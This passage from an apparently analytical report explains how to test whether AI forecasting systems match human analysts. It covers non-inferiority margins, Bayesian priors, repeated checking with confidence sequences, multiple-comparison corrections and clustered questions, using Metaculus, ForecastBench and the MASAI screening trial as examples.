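By the formula in the previous section, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points requires about 1,650 questions, or almost 17 seasons at Metaculus's 99 shared questions a season. Showing that the bots are good enough, meaning within 3 points of the professionals, can take far fewer. If the teams were truly level, about 290 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of showing this. If the bots were truly 1.25 points behind, it would take about 840, because their true score would be only 1.75 points from the 3-point limit.

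### What Spring and Summer 2026 support

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on Metaculus's Spring season, in which the pros finished ahead of the bots. Metaculus warns against reading the result as a tie, because there are too few questions to conclude that the true score is zero.

In Spring 2026, the bots pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points, because the lower end of the interval is −4.87, but they fail one with a margin of 3. The same interval supports equivalence between the teams within 5 points but not within 3. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance, and anyone who picks 5 after seeing −4.87 already knows the bots will pass. The pass was also narrow. If the bots' true score is −1.25, a repeat of the season would meet the 5-point margin only about half the time.

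The average also combines different kinds of question. The bots scored 3.47 on numeric questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no result is the most relevant to the grain ministry, which asks whether a supplier will ban exports. If the yes-or-no scores varied as much as the full set, the interval around their average would run from about −7 to 2, which would not show non-inferiority within the 5-point margin. Metaculus advises giving little weight to these smaller comparisons, so the ministry has no firm answer for yes-or-no questions.

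Another way to compare the teams is to count wins. The professionals scored better on 64 per cent of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, such a result would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Yet the average scores were close, because many of the bots' wins were larger. Equally good forecasters can produce both results. Suppose events have a true chance of 70 per cent, one forecaster always says 80 and another always says 60. Their expected Brier scores are identical, but the first wins seven questions in ten and loses the other three by a larger margin. A count of wins therefore cannot replace a comparison of average scores.

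The Summer 2026 results are weaker evidence that the bots have caught up than the Spring results, even though the gap shrank to 0.26 points. The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in Spring. Wilson also gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change between the two seasons, which implies nearly the same standard error for Summer. The Summer interval therefore runs from about −6.5 to 6, and the bots fail the 5-point margin that they passed in Spring, when their average was worse. A high p-value can come from a small gap, a noisy test or both, so 0.935 does not mean there is a 93.5 per cent chance that the teams are equal.

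Averaging the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This is somewhat better evidence of non-inferiority at a 5-point margin, but still not enough at a 3-point margin. The average also combines two different bot teams, and the ministry may not be able to buy either.

### A margin fixed in advance

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, shows how researchers can set a margin before they have results. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the AI group, a system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the risk scores and, for the riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas. They still decided which women to call back, so the trial tested a way of dividing up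 radiologists' attention rather than an AI working alone.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors find before the next round or within two years of the last one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set the margin at 20 per cent more interval cancers than in the control group. They chose it by considering both the number of interval cancers and the radiologists' workload, which fell by 44 per cent in the interim analysis. They calculated that 100,000 women would give at least 80 per cent power, and made superiority a secondary hypothesis.

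*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the 105,934 women in the trial. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the upper limit of 1.18 was below the margin of 1.20. It would have failed with a margin of 1.15. The trial needed so many women because interval cancers are rare, with only about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group at these rates.

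The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a 35 per cent reduction and an 18 per cent increase. Even so, ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A 12 per cent reduction is the best single estimate, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the researchers designed the trial to test, which is that AI-supported screening is non-inferior.

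An earlier result from the trial shows the opposite mistake. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and those without it found 5.1. The p-value was 0.052, and Lång and colleagues called the detection rates "similar". *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the rates in the full trial were 6.4 and 5.0, with a p-value of 0.0021. The rates had probably differed all along, and the interim analysis was slightly too small to detect the difference.

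The ministry can copy most of this design. Before its trial starts, it can write down the outcome measure, the margin, the number of questions and the reason for accepting any shortfall, such as the analysts' hours it would save. It can calculate separately what a given shortfall would cost in bad purchases. The ministry should also be clear about which arrangement it is testing. If it plans to let the AI decide which questions get two analysts and which get one, MASAI is a close precedent. If it plans to buy grain on the AI's number alone, MASAI offers a method but no evidence that doing so would be safe. Sánchez points out that even for screening, none of MASAI's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

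### Passing for the wrong reasons

Poor test design can make it easier to show that an AI is no worse than humans, even though it makes it harder to show that the AI is better. Suppose someone added 900 questions with obvious answers to the 99 from Spring 2026, and both teams gave the same forecasts on all of them. The average would shrink from −1.25 to −0.12, and the interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.2. The bots would then pass a margin of 1 point, although the added questions provide no new information about them. A superiority test would be almost unaffected, because the gap and its standard error would shrink by about the same proportion. A margin is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of questions, and the ministry should choose the margin and the questions together.

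Copying has a similar effect. An AI that could see the analysts' forecasts and repeat them would score the same as them on every question, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin. Its record would not be evidence of how well it would forecast without them. Metaculus prevents this by hiding the professionals' forecasts.

Non-inferiority to poor forecasters is also worth little. If the ministry's analysts do no better than someone who forecasts the historical average on every question, an AI could match them and still be useless. The MASAI trial had both a relative standard and an absolute one, which required radiologists with AI to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women at the interim analysis. The ministry could likewise require the AI to beat the historical average by a set amount, however well the analysts do.

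Small permitted losses can also add up. Suppose the ministry replaces its analysts with an AI that is truly 4 points worse, then twice replaces the AI with a cheaper one that is another 4 points worse. Each system could pass a 5-point margin against the one before it, but the last would be 12 points worse than the analysts and would give 53 per cent to outcomes they gave 60 per cent. The ministry can prevent this by comparing every new system with the original human standard.

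### The probability that the AI is good enough

An official deciding whether to use the AI may want to know how likely it is that the AI is better, or within the margin. These tests address that only indirectly, because a p-value is the chance of results at least this extreme if some assumption is true. Bayesian analysis gives the probability the official wants. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible gap was before the test, and updates it with the data to give a posterior probability.

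The Spring 2026 result gives a 25 per cent probability that the bots are better than the professionals, assuming a flat prior, which treats every possible gap as equally plausible beforehand. This matches the one-sided p-value of 0.247, as expected with a flat prior. The probability that the bots are no more than 3 points worse is 83 per cent, and the probability that they are no more than 5 points worse is 98 per cent. For Summer 2026, the probability that the bots are better is higher, at 47 per cent, but the probability that they are no more than 5 points worse is lower, at 93 per cent, because the result is less precise.

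Few people would really start with a flat prior. Someone who had followed the series up to mid-2025 might have expected the bots to be about 15 points behind, give or take 5. Someone who was impressed by newer models might have expected the teams to be level, give or take 2. If "give or take" means one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the 99 Spring questions should leave them with these probabilities:

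| Expectation before Spring 2026 | Bots are better | Within 3 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view (flat prior) | 25% | 83% | 98% |
| 15 points behind, give or take 5 | 5% | 53% | 89% |
| Level, give or take 2 | 31% | 96% | over 99% |

All three observers should doubt that the bots are better but think it likely that the bots are within 5 points. They disagree about whether the bots are within 3 points, which the sceptic considers little more likely than not and the optimist considers almost certain. If the ministry required a probability of 95 per cent, its decision would depend on which observer's estimate it used.

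The sceptic's expectation comes from the record of older bots, which may not apply to the new ones. The Spring result is so far from that expectation that the sceptic might reasonably treat the new bots as a different kind of forecaster and give the old seasons less weight. The optimist has a similar problem if the expectation comes from a benchmark with different questions and different humans. A ministry that uses this method should write down its prior before the trial, for the same reason that it fixes its margin in advance, and should also report the answer under a sceptical prior.

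More questions reduce the disagreement. If the average were still −1.25 after 1,650 questions with the same standard deviation, the sceptic and the optimist would both put the chance that the bots are better at less than 1 per cent, and the chance that they are within 3 points at more than 99 per cent.

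## Checking results repeatedly and picking the best of many systems

The tests described so far have a 5 per cent error rate only if the ministry scores one AI system once, after a number of questions it fixed in advance. In practice, officials will look at the results as they arrive and will probably try several systems. Both raise the error rate, even when everyone is honest.

### Stopping when the result looks good

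Suppose the AI and the analysts are equally good, and the ministry plans to ask 300 questions. An official runs the usual test after every 60 questions and will end the trial as soon as it shows a significant difference. Each test alone has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in the five tests is about 14 per cent. With ten tests, one after every 30 questions, it is about 19 per cent.

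| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five separate trials would give at least one false alarm 23 per cent of the time. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier questions. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and an official who kept looking forever would eventually find a significant difference between any two equally good forecasters.

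Stopping early also exaggerates the winner's lead. The standard error after 60 questions is more than twice what it would be after 300, so the AI has to be more than twice as far ahead to pass. If a trial ends at the first check, the measured lead will therefore be large even if the true lead is small.

If the ministry knows in advance how many times it will check the results, it can require a larger difference at each check. With five equally spaced checks, requiring 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall error rate at 5 per cent. This correction fails if a minister asks for a sixth check, or if the ministry extends a trial that ended just short of significance.

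### A test that allows any number of looks

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed a test that remains valid however often you check the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the AI has never been ahead of the analysts on average. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the AI for every question.

1. When a question resolves, the ministry calculates the AI's advantage on it, which is positive if the AI scored better.
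2. The gambler's money after any number of questions is exp(λ × total advantage − ψ(λ) × V). Here λ is the size of the stake, and V measures how much the advantage has varied, by adding up its squared distance from the average of the earlier questions. The term ψ(λ) is a charge, just large enough that the gambler cannot expect to profit if the sceptic is right.
3. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Choe and Ramdas average the results over many stakes.
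4. If the sceptic is right, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40. This rule, Ville's inequality, holds over the whole series of bets and not just at one point in it.

Suppose that on the first question the AI forecasts 0.8, the analysts forecast 0.6, and the stake is 0.25. The gambler's money goes from 1 to 1.03 if the event happens and to 0.93 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.7, the two forecasts are equally good, and the gambler can expect to break even. If it is 0.8, the gambler can expect a gain of about 1 per cent, and gains like that compound over many questions.

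The gambler's running total is an e-process, and a large value is strong evidence that the sceptic is wrong. To test in both directions, the ministry adds a second gambler who backs the analysts, and it declares a difference when either gambler's total reaches 40 units. Each direction has an error rate of one in 40, and the two add up to 5 per cent.

The same bets also produce an interval for the AI's average advantage. The ministry can imagine gamblers betting against each possible value, and keep every value against which no gambler has yet reached 40 units. Recalculating this interval after each question gives a confidence sequence. With 95 per cent probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average advantage up to that point. An ordinary 95 per cent interval gives this assurance only for a single number of questions, chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, officials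 can check the results every day, stop whenever they like or carry on after a disappointing result, and the 95 per cent probability still holds.

The method does not assume that the questions are alike, that either forecaster's skill stays constant or that outcomes follow any particular pattern. It is also exact for small samples, where many standard tests are approximate. It requires a score that stays within fixed limits, such as the Brier score. The log score is unbounded, so its users have to cap extreme forecasts or use a rescaled version.

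The basic method also assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, which is not true of the grain ministry's overlapping three-month questions. Choe and Ramdas provide more conservative tests for forecasts made several steps ahead, but they say that constructing a confidence sequence for such forecasts is an open challenge.

The guarantee covers only the average over the questions asked so far. An earlier sequential test, by Henzi and Ziegel, checks whether one forecaster is ever better than the other, so an AI that was slightly better one day a week and much worse on the other days could pass it. A lead on average may not last either. Choe and Ramdas compared statistical methods for correcting rain forecasts at Brussels airport. One method was significantly ahead of another in 2012, was no longer significantly ahead from late 2012 to late 2015, and was again in 2016.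 Someone who stopped the comparison in 2012 would have been right that the method had done better on average so far, but would have needed a further assumption to predict how it would do over the next three years.

### What the extra looks cost

Checking results repeatedly requires a wider interval. In the simplest case, where the scores vary normally by a known amount, Choe and Ramdas's formula gives an interval that extends at least 3.04 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary one. It is about 55 per cent wider, and making it as narrow as the ordinary interval takes 2.4 times as many questions, so a trial that needed 660 would need about 1,600. The ministry also has to tune the formula to the number of questions at which it most wants a narrow interval. At a tenth of that number, the interval is nearly twice as wide as an ordinary one. The benefit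 is that a trial can end early if one side is far ahead.

Choe and Ramdas tested the method on 10,000 simulated forecasts in which the better forecaster changed over time. With continuous checking, the ordinary confidence interval missed the true value at some point in far more than 5 per cent of repetitions. Their main confidence sequence never missed it, so it was more cautious than necessary.

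They also applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the probabilities published by FiveThirtyEight, a data journalism site, with those implied by the closing odds on Vegas-Odds.com. After the last game, the confidence sequence put FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score between 0.0006 and 0.0027 worse than the odds. A gambler who backed Vegas would have had 2,979 units, compared with the 40 required. The evidence had favoured Vegas since about the 10,000th game.

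The odds beat a forecaster who always said 50 per cent by 0.007 to 0.011, a small difference in practice. The gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench was smaller still, so it would be even harder to confirm in a trial that allows continuous checking.

### How luck picks a winner

Testing many systems causes a similar problem even if nobody looks early. Suppose every system is exactly as good as the analysts, each differs from them by 10 points on a typical question, and the ministry tests each on 100 questions. If the systems' luck is independent, the results look like this:

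| Systems tested | Chance that at least one is "significantly better" | Average lead of the best one (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.014 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.017 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.023 |

A forecaster who really was 10 points closer to the truth would have an expected lead of only 0.010. The best of 20 systems with no advantage will usually show a larger lead by chance. Real systems tend to get lucky or unlucky together because they answer the same questions and often use the same underlying models, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The same problem arises when a vendor tries 20 prompts and shows the ministry only the best one, so the ministry should ask how many versions the vendor tested.

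Public leaderboards compare many systems and are checked often. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary board, which scores new systems on questions generated from data series. By mid-April, only one did. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* called the brief parity "noise in a small sample". The reversal does show that the March ranking was weak evidence of the models' superiority, but the April ranking is also weak evidence that the three models that slipped just below the median are worse than superforecasters. The four results were probably not independent either, since models from one company are likely to make similar errors.

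### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 systems, each needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false winner below 5 per cent, but it can miss systems that really are better.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those declared significant. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. For 20 systems, the threshold starts at 0.0025 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.0025 with each rank. The largest p-value below its own threshold counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. If the four smallest were 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.030, and the rest were above 0.05, the first three systems would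 pass. All four would pass without a correction, and only the first would pass if every p-value were held to 0.05 divided by 20.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applied this procedure to ForecastBench as it stood on 11 August. The analysis is a pseudonymous forum post, but it includes the full method and a link to the code. It covers 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For each entry, Dominus averaged the difference between its Brier score and the market price's, then bootstrapped that average with 2,000 draws.

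At a 5 per cent false discovery rate, 442 entries were worse than the market price and none was better. An entry that copied the price would have scored the same as the price. Dominus describes the market price as the one entrants were shown, but the test used a more accurate price from ten days later. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched or beaten the price that entrants were shown.

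Without the correction, slightly fewer entries (437) count as worse than the market. This is probably because the Benjamini–Hochberg p-value threshold rises with the number of discoveries. It reaches 0.042 by the 442nd of the 527 entries, while the uncorrected test used 0.025 in each direction. In the test for entries better than the market, there were not enough strong results to raise the threshold, so it was 0.000095 for the best entry. The finding that no entry was better therefore means that none had overwhelming evidence in its favour, and a system with a modest real advantage could easily be among the 527.

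Two results stood out before correction:

| Entry | Brier score relative to the market | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi (version of 10 May 2026) | 0.0220 better | 0.0055 to 0.0403 better | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.0173 better | 0.0016 to 0.0354 better | 0.017 |

The intervals suggest that these p-values are one-sided, so a two-sided test would roughly double them. Dominus also points out that 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If none of those had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better by chance, which is how many did.

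### Naming the system in advance

Dominus nevertheless argues that these two results deserve attention without a correction for 527 tests, because other people had named both forecasters three weeks earlier. The principle is sound, because if the ministry writes down the one system it will test before it sees any results, it is running one test, however many other systems exist.

The argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. ForecastBench included superforecasters from the start as its human comparison, so nobody picked them for their score, but their sample has only 57 resolved market questions. Cassi drew attention in July because the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it was the top system on the same leaderboard. Dominus then tested it largely on the results that had put it there, so choosing Cassi was not a prediction, even though some results were still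 to come. A fair test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after July, and preferably only forecasts it made after July.

### Choosing on one set and testing on another

If the ministry does not know which system to name, it can use one set of questions to choose a system and a fresh set to test it. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the second set provides an ordinary test of one system.

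Metaculus selects its bot team this way. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that it ranked the bots on the 227 questions the professionals did not receive, and kept the 99 shared questions for the test. Metaculus compares the first stage to a qualification tournament, and notes that the professionals also earned their places through past results.

Choosing the team by performance on the 99 shared questions would have produced a different team. The bots that finished seventh and eighth for the season were not among the ten best on those questions, while Panshul42 and hypotrochoid-bot were, despite finishing outside the top ten for the season. Some of these two bots' success on the shared questions was probably luck, which would have counted as skill in the comparison with the professionals.

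The ranking rule also matters, because extreme averages often come from small samples. Two bots had average scores good enough for the season's top five, but one had answered only 51 questions and the other 137. Metaculus ranks by total score, which put the first bot 41st and the second 21st.

Later choices in the analysis can also reintroduce selection. Metaculus tried bot teams of many sizes on the shared questions, and the four-bot team scored best. Reporting that team's score as the bots' result would have meant picking a winner on the test questions. Metaculus kept the ten-bot team as its main comparison and warned that the smaller teams' scores were too close to rank.

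Choosing a system on questions separate from those in the final test finds real skill. Wilson reports that in Summer 2026, when the top ten bots almost matched the professionals, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. This method also need not take much of the analysts' time. The ministry can compare 20 systems on hundreds of questions that no analyst answers, then ask its analysts to forecast only in the final test against the chosen system.

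### A high finish in the Metaculus Cup

The fifty-question tournament from which Alexander inferred a dead heat was the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where the AI in third place belonged to a company called Preseen. Third place among more than a thousand entrants is less impressive than it sounds, because most of them answered few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 1,130 people took part and only 54 forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. It also reports that a bot run by Metaculus finished 33rd, which is in the top 3 per cent of all entrants but only in the top 61 per cent of those 54.

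With fifty questions, even the ranking of regular competitors is mostly luck if they are close in skill. Suppose 54 people compete. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other 53 are each off by 10 percentage points, in independent directions. On fifty questions, the perfect forecaster has a 78 per cent chance of beating any one rival. On average, about 12 rivals will finish ahead, so the perfect forecaster will typically place around 12th or 13th and will almost never win. Real forecasters share many of their errors, which makes an outright win more likely but leaves the average place unchanged.

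A high finish by any one of several bots is weaker evidence than a high finish by a bot chosen in advance. If all 54 regulars were equally good and ten of them were bots, at least one bot would finish in the top three 47 per cent of the time. Preseen's third place is therefore little evidence that its system is better than the human who came tenth, or worse than the two who beat it. It is good evidence that the system belongs among serious competitors, because a poor forecaster would be unlikely to place that high over fifty questions.

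Doing well a second time is more informative than doing well once, because the forecasters being tested were already picked out by the first result. When Alexander checked the Summer 2026 Cup partway through, two humans and two AIs from the Spring top ten were in the top ten again, while another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th. If 54 equally good regulars had competed in both seasons, about two of the top ten would have repeated by luck, and four or more would have repeated about 7 per cent of the time. The four repeats therefore suggest lasting differences in skill, though not conclusively.

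One of the two AIs that repeated, laertes, was leading the Summer Cup on 20 August, when AIs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reported those standings but compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. The contest was also unfinished, so laertes's 40-point lead over the human in second place could still change as the remaining questions resolved.

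## Correlated questions and the effective sample size

In 2024 Metaculus asked which of fifteen countries would confirm infections with clade I mpox, one variety of the mpox virus, before 1 January 2025. The outcomes had a common cause, because many of the countries would confirm infections if mpox spread and most would not if it remained contained. Whether a forecaster did well or badly on most of the fifteen questions would therefore depend on how well they judged the spread. The calculations so far would still count the answers as fifteen separate pieces of evidence about the forecaster's skill.

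The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. For the mpox group, it lies somewhere between one, the value if all fifteen outcomes were certain to be the same, and fifteen, the value if they were unrelated.

### Which correlation matters

A comparison of two forecasters depends on whether their score differences are correlated across questions, which is different from whether the outcomes are correlated. Suppose the AI and the analysts each put the chance of mpox reaching each country at either 20 or 30 per cent. The table shows the average score difference if mpox reaches all fifteen countries or none.

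| Forecasts | All fifteen confirm infections | None does |
|---|---|---|
| AI says 30 and analysts say 20 on all fifteen | −0.150 | +0.050 |
| AI is higher on seven and lower on eight | +0.010 | −0.003 |
| AI and analysts agree on all fifteen | 0 | 0 |

The outcomes are perfectly correlated in every row, but this makes the comparison much noisier only in the first. If the AI forecasts a, the analysts forecast h and the outcome is y, the outcome affects the difference in Brier scores only through the term −2(a − h)y. A shared outcome therefore moves the score differences on two questions in the same direction if the AI's forecast is higher than the analysts' on both, while the two effects largely cancel if it is higher on one and lower on the other.

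Score differences can also be correlated when outcomes are not. If the AI reads port notices better than the analysts do, it will have an advantage on every question that depends on them, even if the ports close for unrelated reasons. A test with many such questions would provide little evidence about how well the AI forecasts harvests.

### The clustering formula

Suppose n questions fall into clusters of m questions each, the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, and the clusters are independent of one another. Then

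effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a contribution from every correlated pair. Each question adds its own variance, plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the m − 1 other questions in its cluster. The variance of the average is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions.

With 100 questions in clusters of five and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the questions count as about 45 independent ones. For the fifteen mpox questions with a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 8, so they count as about two independent questions. Adding more countries would hardly help, because a single cluster can never count as more than 1/ρ independent questions, which is two here.

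The next table applies the formula to the 300 questions that the grain ministry might manage in a year.

| How 300 questions are grouped | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clusters of 5 | 214 | 136 | 100 |
| 20 clusters of 15 | 125 | 58 | 38 |
| 5 clusters of 60 | 43 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 cluster of 300 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

Large clusters greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation is weak. The 121 questions on Gaza diplomacy in Bosse and colleagues' generated set would count as only about nine independent questions if their score differences had a correlation of 0.1. Since analysts' time is the scarce resource, the ministry should spend it on many unrelated events with one or two questions each. If it must use clusters of five with a ρ of 0.3, it would need about 1,450 questions to detect a 10-point gap, instead of 660.

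ρ can be estimated from the scores as the share of their total variance that lies between clusters. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI recommendations for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying maintenance rule. Its estimate of ρ averages 0.9, so its roughly 5,000 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 75 per cent grows from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. That estimate uses each model's scores on their own. Pairing removes some of the variation that questions in a cluster share, so the ministry should estimate ρ from the score differences.

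### Metaculus's question weights

Metaculus adjusts for correlation by giving each question a weight. An unrelated question has a weight of 1. A question asked a second time has a weight of ½, and a third time ⅓. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether some number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question has a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Metaculus's largest group had six questions. Applied to the fifteen mpox questions, the rule gives each a weight of 0.25, so the group counts as 3.75 questions. The clustering formula gives the same answer if ρ is about 0.21. The rule implies a different correlation for every group size:

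| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Group counts as | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

A correlation that falls as questions are added makes some sense for a series of thresholds, since a longer series includes thresholds that are further apart. It makes less sense for countries, because adding a question about a fifteenth country does not make the questions about the first two less correlated.

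Metaculus then runs a weighted t-test. The standard error is the weighted standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the total weight, and the degrees of freedom are the total weight minus one. In its analysis, about 40 per cent of questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so 100 questions would count as about 70. If questions are equally noisy, this standard error is correct when each weight equals 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) for the true ρ. If the weights are too high, the test is still overconfident.

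As a check, Metaculus also ran a weighted bootstrap, which draws questions with probabilities proportional to their weights and stops when the number drawn equals the total weight. The bootstrap was usually less conservative than the t-test, although Metaculus had expected the opposite. For one bot, the t-test gave an interval from −14 to 28 and the bootstrap gave −8 to 20. For a bot whose questions had a total weight of only five, the t-test gave −115 to 130 and the bootstrap gave −4 to 10. A bootstrap only redraws scores already in the sample, so it misses most of the uncertainty when the sample is small. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard method.

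The weights changed the rankings a good deal. One bot that had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms rose from 13th place to 6th when those three together counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

Metaculus acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often subjective and reasonable people might disagree about the weights. It used its own judgement to weight questions that were similar but not logically related, such as the favourability ratings of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on two dates. These judgements affect the measured lead as well as its margin of error. Suppose the AI leads by 0.06 on the fifteen mpox questions and is level on 85 unrelated ones. Its overall lead is 0.009 if every question counts equally, but 0.0025 if the mpox group counts as 3.75 questions. Anyone who set the weights after seeing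 the scores could choose between those results. Metaculus planned to assign weights when questions launched, and the ministry should do the same.

### Letting the scores show the clustering

The ministry can avoid guessing ρ if it is willing to say which questions belong together. One method is the cluster-robust standard error, which Miller recommends for language-model tests and gives in a version for score differences. It takes these steps:

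1. Subtract the overall average from each score difference.
2. Add up the results within each cluster and square each cluster's total.
3. Add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

If the AI does 0.1 worse than its average on each of three questions about one port strike, the cluster's total deviation is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. Squaring each deviation separately and adding the results would give only 0.03. The method also accounts for deviations that partly cancel. If the three are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, their total is 0.1, and its square is 0.01.

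Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic's models on three public tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same math questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test with shared passages, it was only 1.10 times as large. Knowing that questions share a source is therefore not enough to tell how much information clustering removes.

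Another method is to bootstrap whole clusters, drawing each with all its questions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used 1,459 questions about experimental results from only 36 papers. Vivalt averaged the errors within each paper, gave papers equal weight and drew papers in her bootstraps. When she compared two settings of the same model, she used the same drawn papers for both, which preserves the benefit of pairing.

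Forecasters can rank differently depending on whether papers or questions are weighted equally. On the 862 questions from 21 papers that all six of Vivalt's models could fairly answer, Claude Fable 5 had the fifth-lowest error when papers counted equally and the second-lowest when questions counted equally. Both rankings are valid, but the first describes accuracy on a typical paper and the second on a typical question. The ministry likewise has to decide whether it wants the better forecaster for a typical question or for a typical crisis, which may produce dozens of questions.

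A mixed model splits each score difference into an overall average, an effect shared by the cluster and a remainder specific to the question. It also estimates ρ and can handle questions that belong to two groups at once, such as a country and a month. It requires extra assumptions, usually that the cluster effects follow a bell curve and that ρ is the same in every cluster. Metaculus's scores had fat tails and some outliers, so the first assumption may not hold for forecasts.

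### Too few clusters

All three methods estimate how much clusters vary by comparing them, so they become unreliable when there are few clusters, however many questions each contains. If two forecasters are equally good, the clusters are the same size and their averages follow a bell curve, Miller's standard error with the usual cutoff of 1.96 would wrongly find a significant difference about 15 per cent of the time with five clusters, 10 per cent with ten and 7 per cent with twenty. The ministry can correct for this by multiplying the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of clusters, and using a t-test with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which raises the cutoff to 2.78 with five clusters. The correction works less well when one cluster is much larger than the others.

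Bootstrapping whole clusters has the same weakness. If all five clusters happen to favour the AI, every redrawn sample will too, and the bootstrap will show no uncertainty about which forecaster is better. Yet if the forecasters are equally good, all five clusters will favour the same side one time in 16. A mixed model with five clusters may estimate the shared effect as zero and so treat every question as independent.

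The wild cluster bootstrap, a popular alternative when there are few clusters, randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' deviations. *Randomization Inference* (2024) warns that with few clusters it appears to need rather restrictive assumptions about how similar the clusters are. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that it can fail even with many clusters if extreme values are common enough. Five clusters also allow only 32 patterns of signs, and each pattern has a mirror image, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below one in 16. The result therefore can't be significant at the 5 per cent level, even if the AI is far better.

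### A shock that touches every question

The worst case is a season in which one event affects every question, because the whole season then becomes one cluster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which touched virtually every question of practical interest. If every pair of score differences had a correlation of just 0.02, the ministry's 660 questions would be equivalent to about 47 independent ones, and adding more questions from that season could never raise that number above 50.

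No test based on a single season can detect this problem, because a shock that moves all the score differences in the AI's favour looks exactly like a lead due to skill. The ministry needs several seasons, with forecasts made on different dates, and for this purpose each season counts as one cluster. Six seasons of three-month questions would take a year and a half and would still give only a few clusters.

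ForecastBench has superforecaster forecasts from only one day, in July 2024. Dominus counts 521 resolved results for them on questions generated from data series, but the benchmark asks each of those questions for up to eight dates. The superforecasters' set had 200 questions, 90 of them from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, so the 521 results come from about 110 questions. If the score differences for different dates of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 521 results would be equivalent to about 180 independent ones.

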